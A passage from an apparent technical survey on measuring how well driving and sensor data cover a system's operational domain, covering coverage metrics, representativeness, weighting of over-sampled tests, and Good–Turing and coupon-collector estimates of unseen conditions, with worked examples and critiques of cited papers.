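| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision at the lowest threshold | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the threshold calibrated for 10% false exclusion | 0.592 | 0.461 |

Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, so almost everything inside the regions was also in the known domain. Recall was low even at the lowest threshold, which admits conditions with an affinity as low as 10⁻¹⁶. Christensen and colleagues attribute the low recall to the absence of records for large parts of the known domain, not to a failure of the reconstruction.

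The recall figures probably still make the regions look better than they are. For the vertical system, 78.9 per cent of the test conditions were inside, so a recall of 0.633 means that the region correctly accepted 49.9 per cent of all the test conditions. The same calculation for the horizontal system gives 48.3 per cent. Both shares are close to the half of the test conditions that the researchers made by altering records. Those conditions lie only about three typical gaps from a record, so nearly all of them should pass such a low threshold. If they did, the regions accepted hardly any of the conditions drawn evenly from the permitted ranges. Separate recall figures for the two halves would show whether this happened.

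More records of the same kind would probably not help. For the vertical system, regions built from 5,000 records had recalls of 0.633 and 0.634 at the lowest threshold, about the same as the region built from all 622,110. Using fewer records keeps the calculation small, but the similar recall also suggests that the simulated encounters repeatedly covered the same parts of the space.

The low recall at the calibrated threshold is consistent with the 10 per cent budget. The budget applies to conditions in the proportions in which they occur in the log, whereas recall also covers permitted conditions that never occurred in the simulations. A region can exclude all of those without using any of its budget.

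Both known domains are also boxes, in which each variable has a range that doesn't depend on the others. A list of ranges, the simplest description, can therefore capture them exactly, and the tests can't show whether autoSAFE would recover a relation that experts had missed. A stronger test would use records from real flights and a domain whose variables depend on one another, such as the landing speeds an aircraft can use in different winds.

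## Coverage: how much of a stated domain the data include

The simulated aircraft encounters left large parts of the permitted conditions without records. Coverage measures such gaps by giving the share of a stated set of conditions that the data or tests include. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows which set it refers to. Suppose the lane camera's log contains dry driving by day and by night, but no rain. The log covers 100 per cent of the set "day, night" and 50 per cent of the set "dry day, wet day, dry night, wet night".

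Some definitions measure coverage against a total that nobody can count. *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a framework for assessing driving data, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes "all of the possible environmental conditions, behaviors, and hazards" in the ODD. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes the number of possible driving scenarios as virtually infinite. To calculate a percentage, an analyst has to replace the individual scenarios with a finite set of types.

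### Two requirements for a usable measure

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) sets two requirements for a measure of how thoroughly a robot has been tested. Testers must be able to calculate it as a percentage, and they must be able to reach 100 per cent in practice. The share of a system's faults that testing has revealed fails the first requirement, because nobody knows the total number of faults. The share of all possible road maps up to some size that have been tested meets the first but fails the second, because there are far too many maps to test.

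The paper's own example is a simulated car in a road network, where a junction's shape is defined only by which of the four compass directions have a road. Excluding the case with no roads, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes. A set of tests that includes 12 of them has 80 per cent coverage.

They then add four types of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. Requiring the tests to include each shape and each type gives 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. Requiring each type at each shape gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. Covering all 60 is more likely to reveal, for example, that the car misjudges how long a lorry takes to clear a certain junction. But the combinations do not specify which direction the lorry comes from, so testers could cover all 60 without running the test that exposes the fault.

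Marking a box as covered relies on a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in every situation in that box. Alexander and colleagues want a theory to support this assumption, based for instance on what has caused trouble for similar systems. They also find it unclear how much confidence coverage below 100 per cent should give. At 90 per cent, the empty boxes might all be harmless, or one might contain the situation in which the system fails.

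There is little evidence that tests chosen for coverage find more faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared them with random tests on a simple simulated car that contained deliberate faults. The two performed similarly, though the tests chosen for coverage did very slightly better.

Logs avoid one problem with planned tests. A simulator's map may include a lorry and a crossroads, but the tested car may never meet the lorry at the crossroads. Alexander and colleagues therefore prefer to mark situations as covered based on what happened during a run, which is what a log records.

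### Coverage and completeness

Coverage cannot show whether the stated set is complete, meaning that it contains every condition that matters. If the lane camera's list of conditions leaves out spray from lorries, coverage can reach 100 per cent whether or not the fleet ever drove through spray. Roßberg and colleagues criticise label-based coverage measures for depending heavily on expert knowledge and for being unable to detect scenarios outside the labels that experts defined.

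"Completeness" has no generally accepted definition, according to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Of the six kinds of measure the paper reviews, completeness had received the least discussion. The paper describes coverage as breadth and completeness as depth. A scenario is complete in this sense if its description includes all the necessary details, such as speeds, road layout and lighting. A log could therefore contain complete descriptions of a thousand cut-ins even if none of them happened at night. The paper also cites an approach that treats the completeness of a list of scenario categories as a yes-or-no property, which is closer to the meaning used here.

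### Four measures for driving data

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask two questions about scenarios extracted from a log. Do the scenarios cover the ODD? And do they cover the log itself?

Their measure for the ODD uses tags, which are labels such as "rain" or "lorry nearby". A scenario belongs to a category and can have several tags. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the analyst wants at least n for each combination of tag and category, then

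Coverage_tag(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over every combination. For example, the lane camera's log might contain these counts:

| | Cut-in | Vehicle ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 25 | 10 |
| Low sun | 4 | 0 |

With n = 10, the four cells contribute 10, 10, 4 and 0, so coverage is 24/40 = 60 per cent. The limit of n per cell prevents common conditions from making up for missing ones. Without it, coverage would be 39/40 = 97.5 per cent, even though one cell is empty. The result also depends on n. The same log has 75 per cent coverage with n = 1 and 39 per cent with n = 25.

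The other three measures take their denominators from the log:

- **By time.** Coverage_T(n) = Σₜ min(n, M(t)) / (n|T|), where T is the set of recorded moments and M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t. With n = 1, this is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- **By actor.** Coverage_A = |A ∩ B| / |A|, where A is the set of relevant actors, such as all vehicles that come within 50 metres, and B is the set of actors that take part in at least one scenario.
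- **By actor over time.** Coverage_AT = (1/|A|) Σₐ (1/|Tₐ|) Σₜ min(1, K(a, t)), where Tₐ is the set of moments at which actor a is relevant and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that involve it at moment t.

Suppose a lorry stays near the car carrying the lane camera for eight seconds and takes part in a scenario for two of them. A motorcycle stays near for four seconds and takes part in a scenario throughout, and a van passes without taking part in any. Coverage by actor is 2/3, or about 67 per cent. Coverage by actor over time is (0.25 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 42 per cent.

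These three measures can show that a list of categories ignores part of a log, but they cannot detect conditions in the ODD that were never logged. A fleet whose ODD includes rain could therefore reach 100 per cent on all three without ever having driven in rain.

### A test on motorway data

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp tried the measures on highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle and assumed it could see everything within 100 metres, which gave 109,986 short records. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from these records using rules for ten scenario categories. The most common category was following a vehicle at steady speed, with 102,308 scenarios, and the least common was merging into an occupied lane, with 819.

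The 18 tags described the type, position, relative speed and movement of the surrounding vehicles. With n = 10, tag coverage was 100 per cent, because even the smallest of the 180 cells contained 12 scenarios. With n = 100, the published counts give about 97 per cent.

None of these tags describes the weather or the light, and highD was recorded only on fine days. If the list also included "rain" and "night", coverage with n = 10 would fall only to 18/20, or 90 per cent, although the dataset contains neither. De Gelder and colleagues suggest calculating tag coverage separately for different groups of tags, such as environmental conditions and road features. Coverage for a group consisting of "rain" and "night" would be zero, which is more informative than the overall 90 per cent.

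Coverage by time was about 75 per cent. In the remaining moments, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised coverage to 100 per cent.

This increase required no new data. The existing list had categories for following a vehicle that was cruising, accelerating or braking, so a category for having no vehicle to follow filled the gap almost by definition. The new category also groups situations that a safety engineer might want to separate. In another log, an empty lane and a lane blocked by a fallen load could both count as "no leading vehicle". De Gelder and colleagues give the more extreme example of two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which together would cover every moment of any log. False detections can also raise the coverage figure, because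 a moment counts as covered even if the software has misidentified the scenario.

Full coverage by time therefore means only that every moment has a label. The original figure of 75 per cent was more useful because it led the researchers to examine the moments their list did not cover.

The new category also makes 100 per cent tag coverage impossible. One of the 18 tags is "same lane in front", which cannot occur when there is no leading vehicle, so at least one of the 198 cells (18 tags by 11 categories) must stay empty. The analyst can remove impossible cells from the denominator, but must first decide which empty cells are impossible and which are merely unrecorded. More generally, adding categories accounts for more of the log but tends to lower tag coverage, because the added categories are usually rare and their cells are hard to fill.

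For coverage by actor, the researchers counted only the vehicles that define each scenario, such as the car that cuts in. All vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane were covered. Some vehicles within 15 metres were not, mostly because the second vehicle ahead can also be that close in a traffic jam. Coverage fell considerably when the researchers included neighbouring lanes, where a vehicle counted only during certain manoeuvres, such as overtaking. The lower coverage would matter for a system that plans lane changes, though it may not for a camera that only reads lane markings.

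The 2024 paper leaves open how much coverage is enough. It was part of SUNRISE, a European project to develop a framework for assessing the safety of automated vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook* (2025), a type-approval authority has demonstrated the framework in use. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues, also part of SUNRISE, still lists validating and standardising scenario measures among the research gaps.

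*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes two successive projects for using scenario databases together. The first, SUNRISE, created a single point of access to separate databases, many of which cover only one country or region. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of coverage and representativeness for sets of scenarios drawn from several databases. Pooling could fill cells that one fleet cannot fill alone, such as snow for a fleet based in a warm country. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a similar use of tag coverage to measure how many types of road context a learned route planner's training data include.

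### Combinations of conditions

The tag measure checks each tag with each category but not tags with each other. A log can therefore have full coverage for "rain" and for "night" without containing a single rainy night. Checking combinations solves this, but the number of cells rises quickly. With ten variables that each have five values, the numbers are:

| Combinations to include | Number of cells |
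|---|---|
| Single values | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Pairs of values | 45 × 25 = 1,125 |
| Triples of values | 120 × 125 = 15,000 |
| All ten variables together | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 |

Each record fills ten of the single-value cells and 45 of the pair cells, but only one cell in the last row. Five well-chosen records can therefore include every value of every variable, and a few dozen can include every pair of values. Including every combination of all ten variables takes at least 9,765,625 records, or 113 days of tests at one per second.

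Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which leaves out many combinations of three or more values. Suppose the lane camera can cope with any two of a wet road, low sun and worn markings, but not with all three. A tester runs four drives:

| Drive | Wet road | Low sun | Worn markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

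For any two of the columns, the drives include all four combinations of yes and no, so pairwise coverage is 100 per cent. Yet the drives do not include the one combination in which the camera fails. With ten variables of five values each, 40 records can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of any three variables, or 32 per cent.

All these figures also depend on how finely the analyst divides each variable. Using ten values per variable instead of five raises the number of pairs to cover from 1,125 to 4,500, so the same log would usually cover a smaller share of them.

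### How often each condition occurs

Coverage gives every cell the same weight, however often its conditions occur. In Wiesbrock's example, two testers evaluated a dog-and-cat program, one with mostly cats and the other with mostly dogs. Both had full coverage of the animals, even with n = 100, but they measured accuracies of 94 and 86 per cent instead of the true 90.7.

Either tester could have corrected the result by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its real share, which gives 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95 = 90.7. The correction makes the result somewhat less precise. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the weighted result of the tester with only 100 dogs, compared with about 0.9 for a sample of 1,000 images in the real proportions.

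Wiesbrock proposes a way to obtain such weights for a whole ODD, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. The modeler builds it as follows:

1. List the things that can occur and their attributes, and divide continuous attributes into ranges. Each combination of values is a class of situations.
2. Give each attribute a marginal distribution, which states how often each value occurs regardless of the other attributes. Each season, for example, has a probability of 0.25. For wind, the modeler can enter a standard curve from meteorology, and the software calculates the probability of each range.
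3. Describe the dependencies. Some are logical, such as "no snow when it is warm". Others are functions, such as a curve for how temperature changes over the day.
4. Let an algorithm find a joint distribution that keeps the marginals and follows the described dependencies as closely as possible.
5. Convert the result into a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probabilities of each attribute for every value of the attributes it depends on. The software can then draw test cases at random in realistic proportions.

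The modeler could write the Bayesian network directly, but would then have to fill in a table of conditional probabilities for every attribute. Splitting one range would mean changing many of these probabilities by hand, which Wiesbrock considers unmanageable for a realistic ODD.

A small railway example shows what the algorithm adds. Suppose 60 per cent of track sections are on regional lines and 40 per cent on high-speed lines, and half of all sections have tight curves. The modeler states that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. The marginals are compatible with any of these joint distributions:

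| | Regional, tight | Regional, gentle | High-speed, tight | High-speed, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependency | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noisy dependency (β = 1) | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Strongest dependency | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The algorithm finds the last row by solving a transport problem, placing the probability to minimize the average distance from the stated relation. To allow for noise, it weights each combination by exp(−βd²), where d is the number of classes between the combination and the relation, then rescales the table until the marginals are right again. Increasing β moves the result from near the first row to near the last.

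Tight curves occur on 50 per cent of high-speed sections in the first row, 23 per cent in the second and none in the third. All three rows are consistent with the published statistics on line types and curves, so those statistics cannot be used to determine which row is right. Logs of each train's route could help, because they would show how often tight curves occur on high-speed lines.

Wiesbrock suggests comparing the model's marginals with observed frequencies and checking its dependencies with correlation or variance tests. If the labels in the data are coarser than the model's classes, the analyst first merges classes, for example "dog" and "cat" into "animal". With enough labelled data, the analyst can also derive the model from the data.

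The railway model has not been through such a comparison. Wiesbrock assumes several of its distributions, such as equal numbers of left and right curves, and leaves a detailed trial on a real AI system to future work. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial tests. His example also makes it plausible that a team could build and maintain such a model.

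### Measuring representativeness

Data are representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in real operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how far a set of test scenarios departs from this, using the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σₖ |πₖ − θₖ|

Here πₖ is the share of test scenarios in category k, and θₖ is that category's share in real operation. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. For the testers of the dog-and-cat program, the distances are 0.33 and 0.47. Because the program's accuracy differs by 10 percentage points between the animals, these distances mean that the testers' results differ from the true figure by 3.3 and 4.7 points.

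The real shares are uncertain, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from a prior estimate and update it with observed counts. They vary the prior's weight from the equivalent of 5 observations to 20 and report a range of distances.

Their demonstration uses five variables with two values each, which gives 32 categories. They generated 1,600 test scenarios and over-sampled the harder conditions, for example by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and of night by 1.25. They still reported distances of only 0.001 to 0.005 and concluded that the scenarios were highly representative.

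The likely explanation is that they updated the prior with the counts from the test scenarios themselves. Since 1,600 scenarios far outweigh a prior worth at most 20 observations, the supposed real distribution would then be almost a copy of the test set. The results fit this explanation, because the distance rises with the weight of the prior in almost exactly the proportion this would produce. Comparing the test scenarios directly with the prior, using the paper's probabilities and multipliers, gives a distance of roughly 0.1.

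No one can prove from a log alone that it is representative, either. The ferry operator would need outside weather records to find out how many stormy days were missing from its log. For road vehicles, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention traffic surveys and meteorological archives as possible sources for the prior. These would work equally well for checking a log.

### Representative and over-sampled data

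Representative data can be used to estimate how often a system will fail in service, while data that over-sample rare hazards are better for testing how well it copes with them. Some test generators go further and aim for equal numbers of each situation. The generator in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) counts how often each situation has occurred and chooses new tests to make the distribution nearly uniform. The overall failure rate in such tests is a poor guide to the failure rate on the road.

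The lane camera's daylight group shows the difference. As before, 2 per cent of the windows have low sun, and the camera fails in 20 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. An engineer has time to test 1,000 windows:

| | Real proportions | Half low sun, half ordinary daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with low sun | 20 | 500 |
| Expected failures in low sun | 4 | 100 |
| Standard error of the low-sun failure rate | 9 points | 1.8 points |
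| Unweighted overall failure rate | 0.5% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate after weighting | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.2 points | 0.14 points |

The over-sampled test gives a much better estimate of the failure rate in low sun. After weighting, it also gives a slightly better estimate of the overall rate, because most failures occur in low sun, which it samples most heavily. The weighting depends on knowing how common low sun is. If its true share is 4 per cent instead of the assumed 2, the overall failure rate is 0.9 per cent, and running more tests would not correct the error.

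Weighting also cannot help if the engineer tests no windows with low sun, because there is no result to weight. Wiesbrock therefore requires test cases in every class that occurs with more than negligible probability. If the engineer never separates low sun from other daylight, the weights for "daylight" cannot correct for too much or too little low sun. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, which is his version of the uniformity hypothesis.

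Testing in real proportions becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Suppose the permitted failure rate is p₀ and the true rate is p. Wiesbrock gives the number of random tests needed as

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

where α and β are the accepted probabilities of wrongly rejecting a good system and wrongly accepting a bad one (this β has nothing to do with the noise setting above), and z is the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution. If the permitted rate is 1 per cent, the true rate is half that and both error probabilities are 5 per cent, the engineer needs about 3,100 tests. For a permitted rate of one in a million, the number is about 32 million.

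Op den Camp and de Gelder instead use a continuous log to measure exposure, meaning how often each scenario occurs, and simulations to estimate the probability and severity of a crash in that scenario. They estimate the risk by multiplying the three values for each scenario and adding up the results over all scenarios in the ODD. The engineer can then simulate a rare hazard as many times as necessary without making it appear common.

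This seems the best use of a log, but a log measures exposure least well for rare scenarios, where exposure matters most here. Alexander and colleagues warn that any estimate of real frequencies will be at least slightly wrong and that some situations will be more common than expected. They suggest a wide margin. With a safety target of one in a million, for example, testers might ignore a situation only if its estimated probability is below one in 100 million.

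Even a correct overall rate can hide an unacceptable result for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a system for detecting people on railway tracks that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin but two in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement even though it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately and drawing each group's test cases from the conditions its members encounter. The maker of the lane camera could set a separate limit for low sun, which the camera would have to meet however rarely low sun occurs.

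## Estimating how much has not been seen

Measures of coverage start from a list of conditions, so they miss any type that nobody has listed. A log of past trips cannot be used to identify those types either, but it does contain evidence of how common they are. The larger the share of recent trips that added a new condition to the log, the more likely the next trip is to add one.

### The chance of missing one type

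Suppose that hail occurs on a share p of all trips. One trip misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent trips all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst wants this probability to be at most 5 per cent, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If hail occurs on one trip in a thousand, a log needs about 3,000 trips to include it at least once with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence the numerator rises to 4.6, and the log needs about 4,600 trips.

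The rule also gives an upper limit on how often an unseen condition occurs. After 3,000 trips without hail, the analyst can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a hail rate above one trip in a thousand. The same calculation produced the 16 per cent limit on the failure rate of a system that had passed all 17 of its tests.

However, the rule applies to only one type at a time. If a hundred rare types each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on a trip, each still has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from the log after 3,000 trips. On average, about five will be missing, and the chance that the log contains all hundred is only 0.6 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 7,600 trips.

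### The coupon collector's problem

Someone who collects football stickers in random packets faces the same question: how many must they buy to complete the album? Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use this "coupon collector's problem" to decide when engineers can stop collecting driving data. Their method has four steps:

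1. Assign the scenarios in the log to types and calculate each type's share.
2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, p_new, and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type, including the hypothetical one, has appeared. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, within which 95 per cent (or 99 per cent) of the simulations finish.

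If the log contains more than S scenarios, Hauer and colleagues consider the list of types complete down to the probability p_new. In one example, their invented motorway log has 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. With p_new = 0.0001 and 99 per cent confidence, S is 46,561, so data collection can stop. Lowering p_new to 0.00001 raises S to 512,982, so collection must continue.

They interpret the first result as a 99 per cent probability that there is no undiscovered type with a probability of 0.0001 or more. The simulation supports the weaker statement that a log of this size would probably have included such a type if there were one. The method adds only one hypothetical type, so it also underestimates the data needed when there are many, as in the example of the hundred rare types.

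### Why 128 categories needed so much more data than 64

Roßberg and colleagues applied this method in 2025 to the categories that their neural network had formed from motorway traffic. The table shows the number of scenarios needed for 95 per cent confidence, along with the results for the four distributions that Hauer and colleagues used. (Three of those were invented, and the six-type city distribution came from published driving data.)

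| Source of the types | Number of types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer, motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer, city | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| Hauer, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
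| Roßberg | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to 3/p, where p is the probability of the rarest type, because the other types have nearly always appeared by the time the rarest one does. In the first three rows, the hypothetical type is rarer than any known type, so its probability determines the result and the number of known types hardly matters.

With 64 categories and p_new = 0.001, the total was 3,853, so the rarest category probably held around ten of the 9,841 training scenarios, about the same share as the hypothetical type. With 128 categories, the total was 29,986, as expected if the rarest category held a single scenario. Its share would then be 1/9,841, and three times 9,841 is about 29,500. Doubling the number of categories therefore increased the data requirement almost eightfold by producing one very small category.

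Roßberg and colleagues say their results contradict the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter, but Hauer and colleagues had already found the same effect in the 30-type city distribution, which includes fifteen types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Roßberg's three results are also nearly equal in the last column, where the hypothetical type is the rarest in every row.

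This causes a problem when the method is used to decide when to stop collecting data. If any category in a log of n scenarios contains only one scenario, its estimated probability is 1/n and the method requires about 3n scenarios, so the log is always too small. If the team collects three times as much data and finds another category with a single scenario, the larger log is also too small. Of the nine combinations that Roßberg and colleagues tried, only the one with 64 categories and p_new = 0.001 needed fewer scenarios than the training set contained.

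The category shares also differ from those on the road, because the researchers balanced the training set by manoeuvre. About two-thirds of its scenarios came before a lane change. In the full recordings, the share is about 2 per cent, because one vehicle in ten changes lanes and a typical vehicle is visible for about 4.5 three-second windows. A lane-change category that makes up one in 10,000 training scenarios might make up one in 300,000 on the road, so finding it would take about 900,000 windows instead of 30,000.

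Roßberg and colleagues also ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required. The formula is 1.96²σ²/e², where σ is the standard deviation of the number of draws and e is the accepted error in its mean. It gave a figure in the trillions, so they ran 100,000 simulations and described their results as approximations. The figure was probably so large because they give e as 0.01, whereas Hauer and colleagues set it to 1 per cent of the mean. If the rarest type has a probability of 0.0001, the mean and σ are both about 10,000. An error of 0.01 draws then requires 3.8 trillion simulations, but an error of 1 per cent of the mean, or 100 draws, requires only about 38,000. The results also look sound, since those in the last column are all within about 1 per cent of 3/p. The balanced training set is a much more serious limitation.

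### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all types that have not yet appeared in the log. Unlike the coupon-collector method, it doesn't start from a guess about the probability of an unseen type.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short derivation. Take one record out of a log of n records and check whether its type still appears among the rest. If that record was the only one of its type, the type has disappeared, and the record would have been a novelty had it arrived last. Otherwise the type is still there. Repeating this for every record produces a novelty exactly f₁ times, where f₁ is the number of types with a single record. The estimated probability that the next record will bring a new type is therefore

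missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Strictly, this is an unbiased estimate for a log of n − 1 records, because each check leaves out one record. The difference is negligible in a large log.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 trips, each assigned to one type of condition. The log contains 100 types, 40 of which occurred on only one trip. The missing mass is then about 40/10,000 = 0.4 per cent, so about one trip in 250 should have a type that is not in the log. The estimate does not give the number of unseen types, because the 0.4 per cent could belong to four types with a probability of one in a thousand each, or to four thousand types with a probability of one in a million each.

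According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of using AI to discover knowledge, standard results show that the error of the estimate is at most on the order of 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors and small biases. For 10,000 trips, that is one percentage point, which is larger than the estimate itself. The actual error is usually much smaller when few types have a single record. For example, the random variation in a count of 40 is about √40 ≈ 6, or 0.06 percentage points.

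### Merging types lowers the estimate

In the fleet's log, a type might be a combination of weather, light and road layout. One trip took place in hail at dusk on a roundabout and another in hail at dusk on a bridge, and each is the only trip of its type. If the analyst drops road layout, both trips become "hail at dusk", a type with two trips, and neither counts towards f₁. If the same change leaves only 8 of the 40 single-trip types, the estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.08 per cent, even though the fleet has done no more driving and the roads are the same.

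Both estimates can be correct, because the first covers new combinations of weather, light and layout, while the second leaves out layout. The missing mass depends on how finely the types are defined. It is zero if there is a single type called "driving", and 100 per cent if the description includes exact position and time, because every trip is then unique. An estimate of 0.08 per cent is therefore reassuring only if the system behaves similarly throughout each merged type, which is the uniformity hypothesis.

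The neural network puts every scenario into an existing category, so once all 64 are in use, no future scenario can count as a new type and the missing mass is zero by construction. A category with one scenario may also result from the way training revives idle entries as much as from rare traffic. Estimating the missing mass requires a grouping method that can create new types, or a distance check like the one Neumeier and colleagues added.

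### Types with too few records

A type with one record is no longer missing, but one record is rarely enough to train or test a system. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of records, τ. Their blind-spot mass is the total probability of all types with fewer than τ records:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every type x with N(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of type x in operation and N(x) is its number of records. When τ = 1, the sum is the missing mass. They also propose multiplying each term by a weight for the harm a failure could cause, so that a rarely recorded fall counts for more than a rarely recorded walk.

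The researchers tried the measure on three small datasets. The first held 1,674 short windows of data from motion sensors that people wore during 12 activities. The second, from the public PAMAP2 collection, held 1,533 windows from two people and 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt to the description raised the number of types in PAMAP2 from 14 to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time. The third held 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9 per cent both for the hospital data and for the first motion dataset under a finer description than the 12 activities.

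This agreement is weak evidence for the general property of machine-learning systems that Pal and colleagues infer from it. In the hospital data, 94.9 per cent is 261 of the 275 admissions, so at most two diagnoses can have reached five admissions among the remaining 14. This is unsurprising when 275 people are divided among so many possible diagnoses. The figure for the motion data depends on how finely the researchers divided tilt and intensity.

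They present the measure as an application of Good–Turing estimation, but their results use the raw frequency N(x)/n as the probability of each type. This gives every unseen type a probability of zero, so the calculated missing mass is always zero. The leave-one-out argument gives a correction. After a record is removed, its type has fewer than τ records left if it had at most τ before. The better estimate is therefore the share of records whose type has at most τ records, instead of fewer than τ. In the fleet's log, suppose 40 types occurred once, 12 twice and 6 three times. For τ = 3, raw frequencies give (40 + 24)/10,000 = 0.64 per cent, and the corrected estimate is (40 + 24 + 18)/10,000 = 0.82 per cent.

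The paper also splits a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-recorded types + B × accuracy on the others

The equation limits accuracy only if the model does badly on rarely recorded types, though Pal and colleagues describe it as a ceiling that the data impose. A model may do well on these types if it has learned enough from similar ones. If B is 95 per cent and accuracy on the well-recorded types is 99 per cent, overall accuracy is about 98 per cent when the model achieves 98 per cent on the rarely recorded types, and about 62 per cent when it achieves 60. An engineer can use a high blind-spot mass to see where there is little evidence, but needs tests to find out whether the system fails there.

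### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A fleet manager may want to know how many new types another year of driving would bring. The question goes back to the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find on a return trip. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) divides such forecasts into three ranges according to r, the ratio of future to existing data.

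For r up to 1, meaning no more new data than the log already holds, the standard method is the Good–Toulmin estimator:

new types ≈ r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − …

where f₂ is the number of types with two records, and so on. Suppose the fleet's log has the counts above, plus 4 types that occurred four times and 3 that occurred five times. For 5,000 more trips, r is 0.5, and the forecast is 20 − 3 + 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.09 ≈ 18 new types. Simply multiplying the missing mass by 5,000 trips would give 20, which is too high because each discovery leaves less to discover. Eriksson's formula for the expected squared error gives about 28 here, so the forecast would typically be off by about 5. Eriksson also proves that, in the worst case, the estimator's average error is within a factor of two of the best that any method can achieve.

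The estimator becomes unreliable when r is greater than 1, because the powers of r grow. For 30,000 more trips, r is 3 and the first five terms are 120 − 108 + 162 − 324 + 729, and later terms are larger still. Other estimators give the later terms less weight and can work until r is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of logged trips, which is about 9 for 10,000 trips.

Forecasts beyond that need an assumption about the rare types. The usual one is a power law, in which the number of types with a probability above x is proportional to x^(−α) for some α between 0 and 1. Eriksson estimates α as the share of observed types that have a single record, and the forecast is

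new types ≈ (types seen so far) × ((1 + r)^α − 1)

The fleet has encountered 100 types, 40 of them only once, so α is 0.4. Extending the log from 10,000 trips to a million makes r = 99, and the forecast is 100 × (100^0.4 − 1) ≈ 530 new types. If only 100 types remained undiscovered, the first 10,000 trips might have looked much the same, and the forecast would be more than five times too high. A log can therefore support a fairly reliable forecast for another period of similar length, but a forecast for a hundred times as much driving depends mainly on the assumed shape of the tail.

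### Dependent records and a changing world

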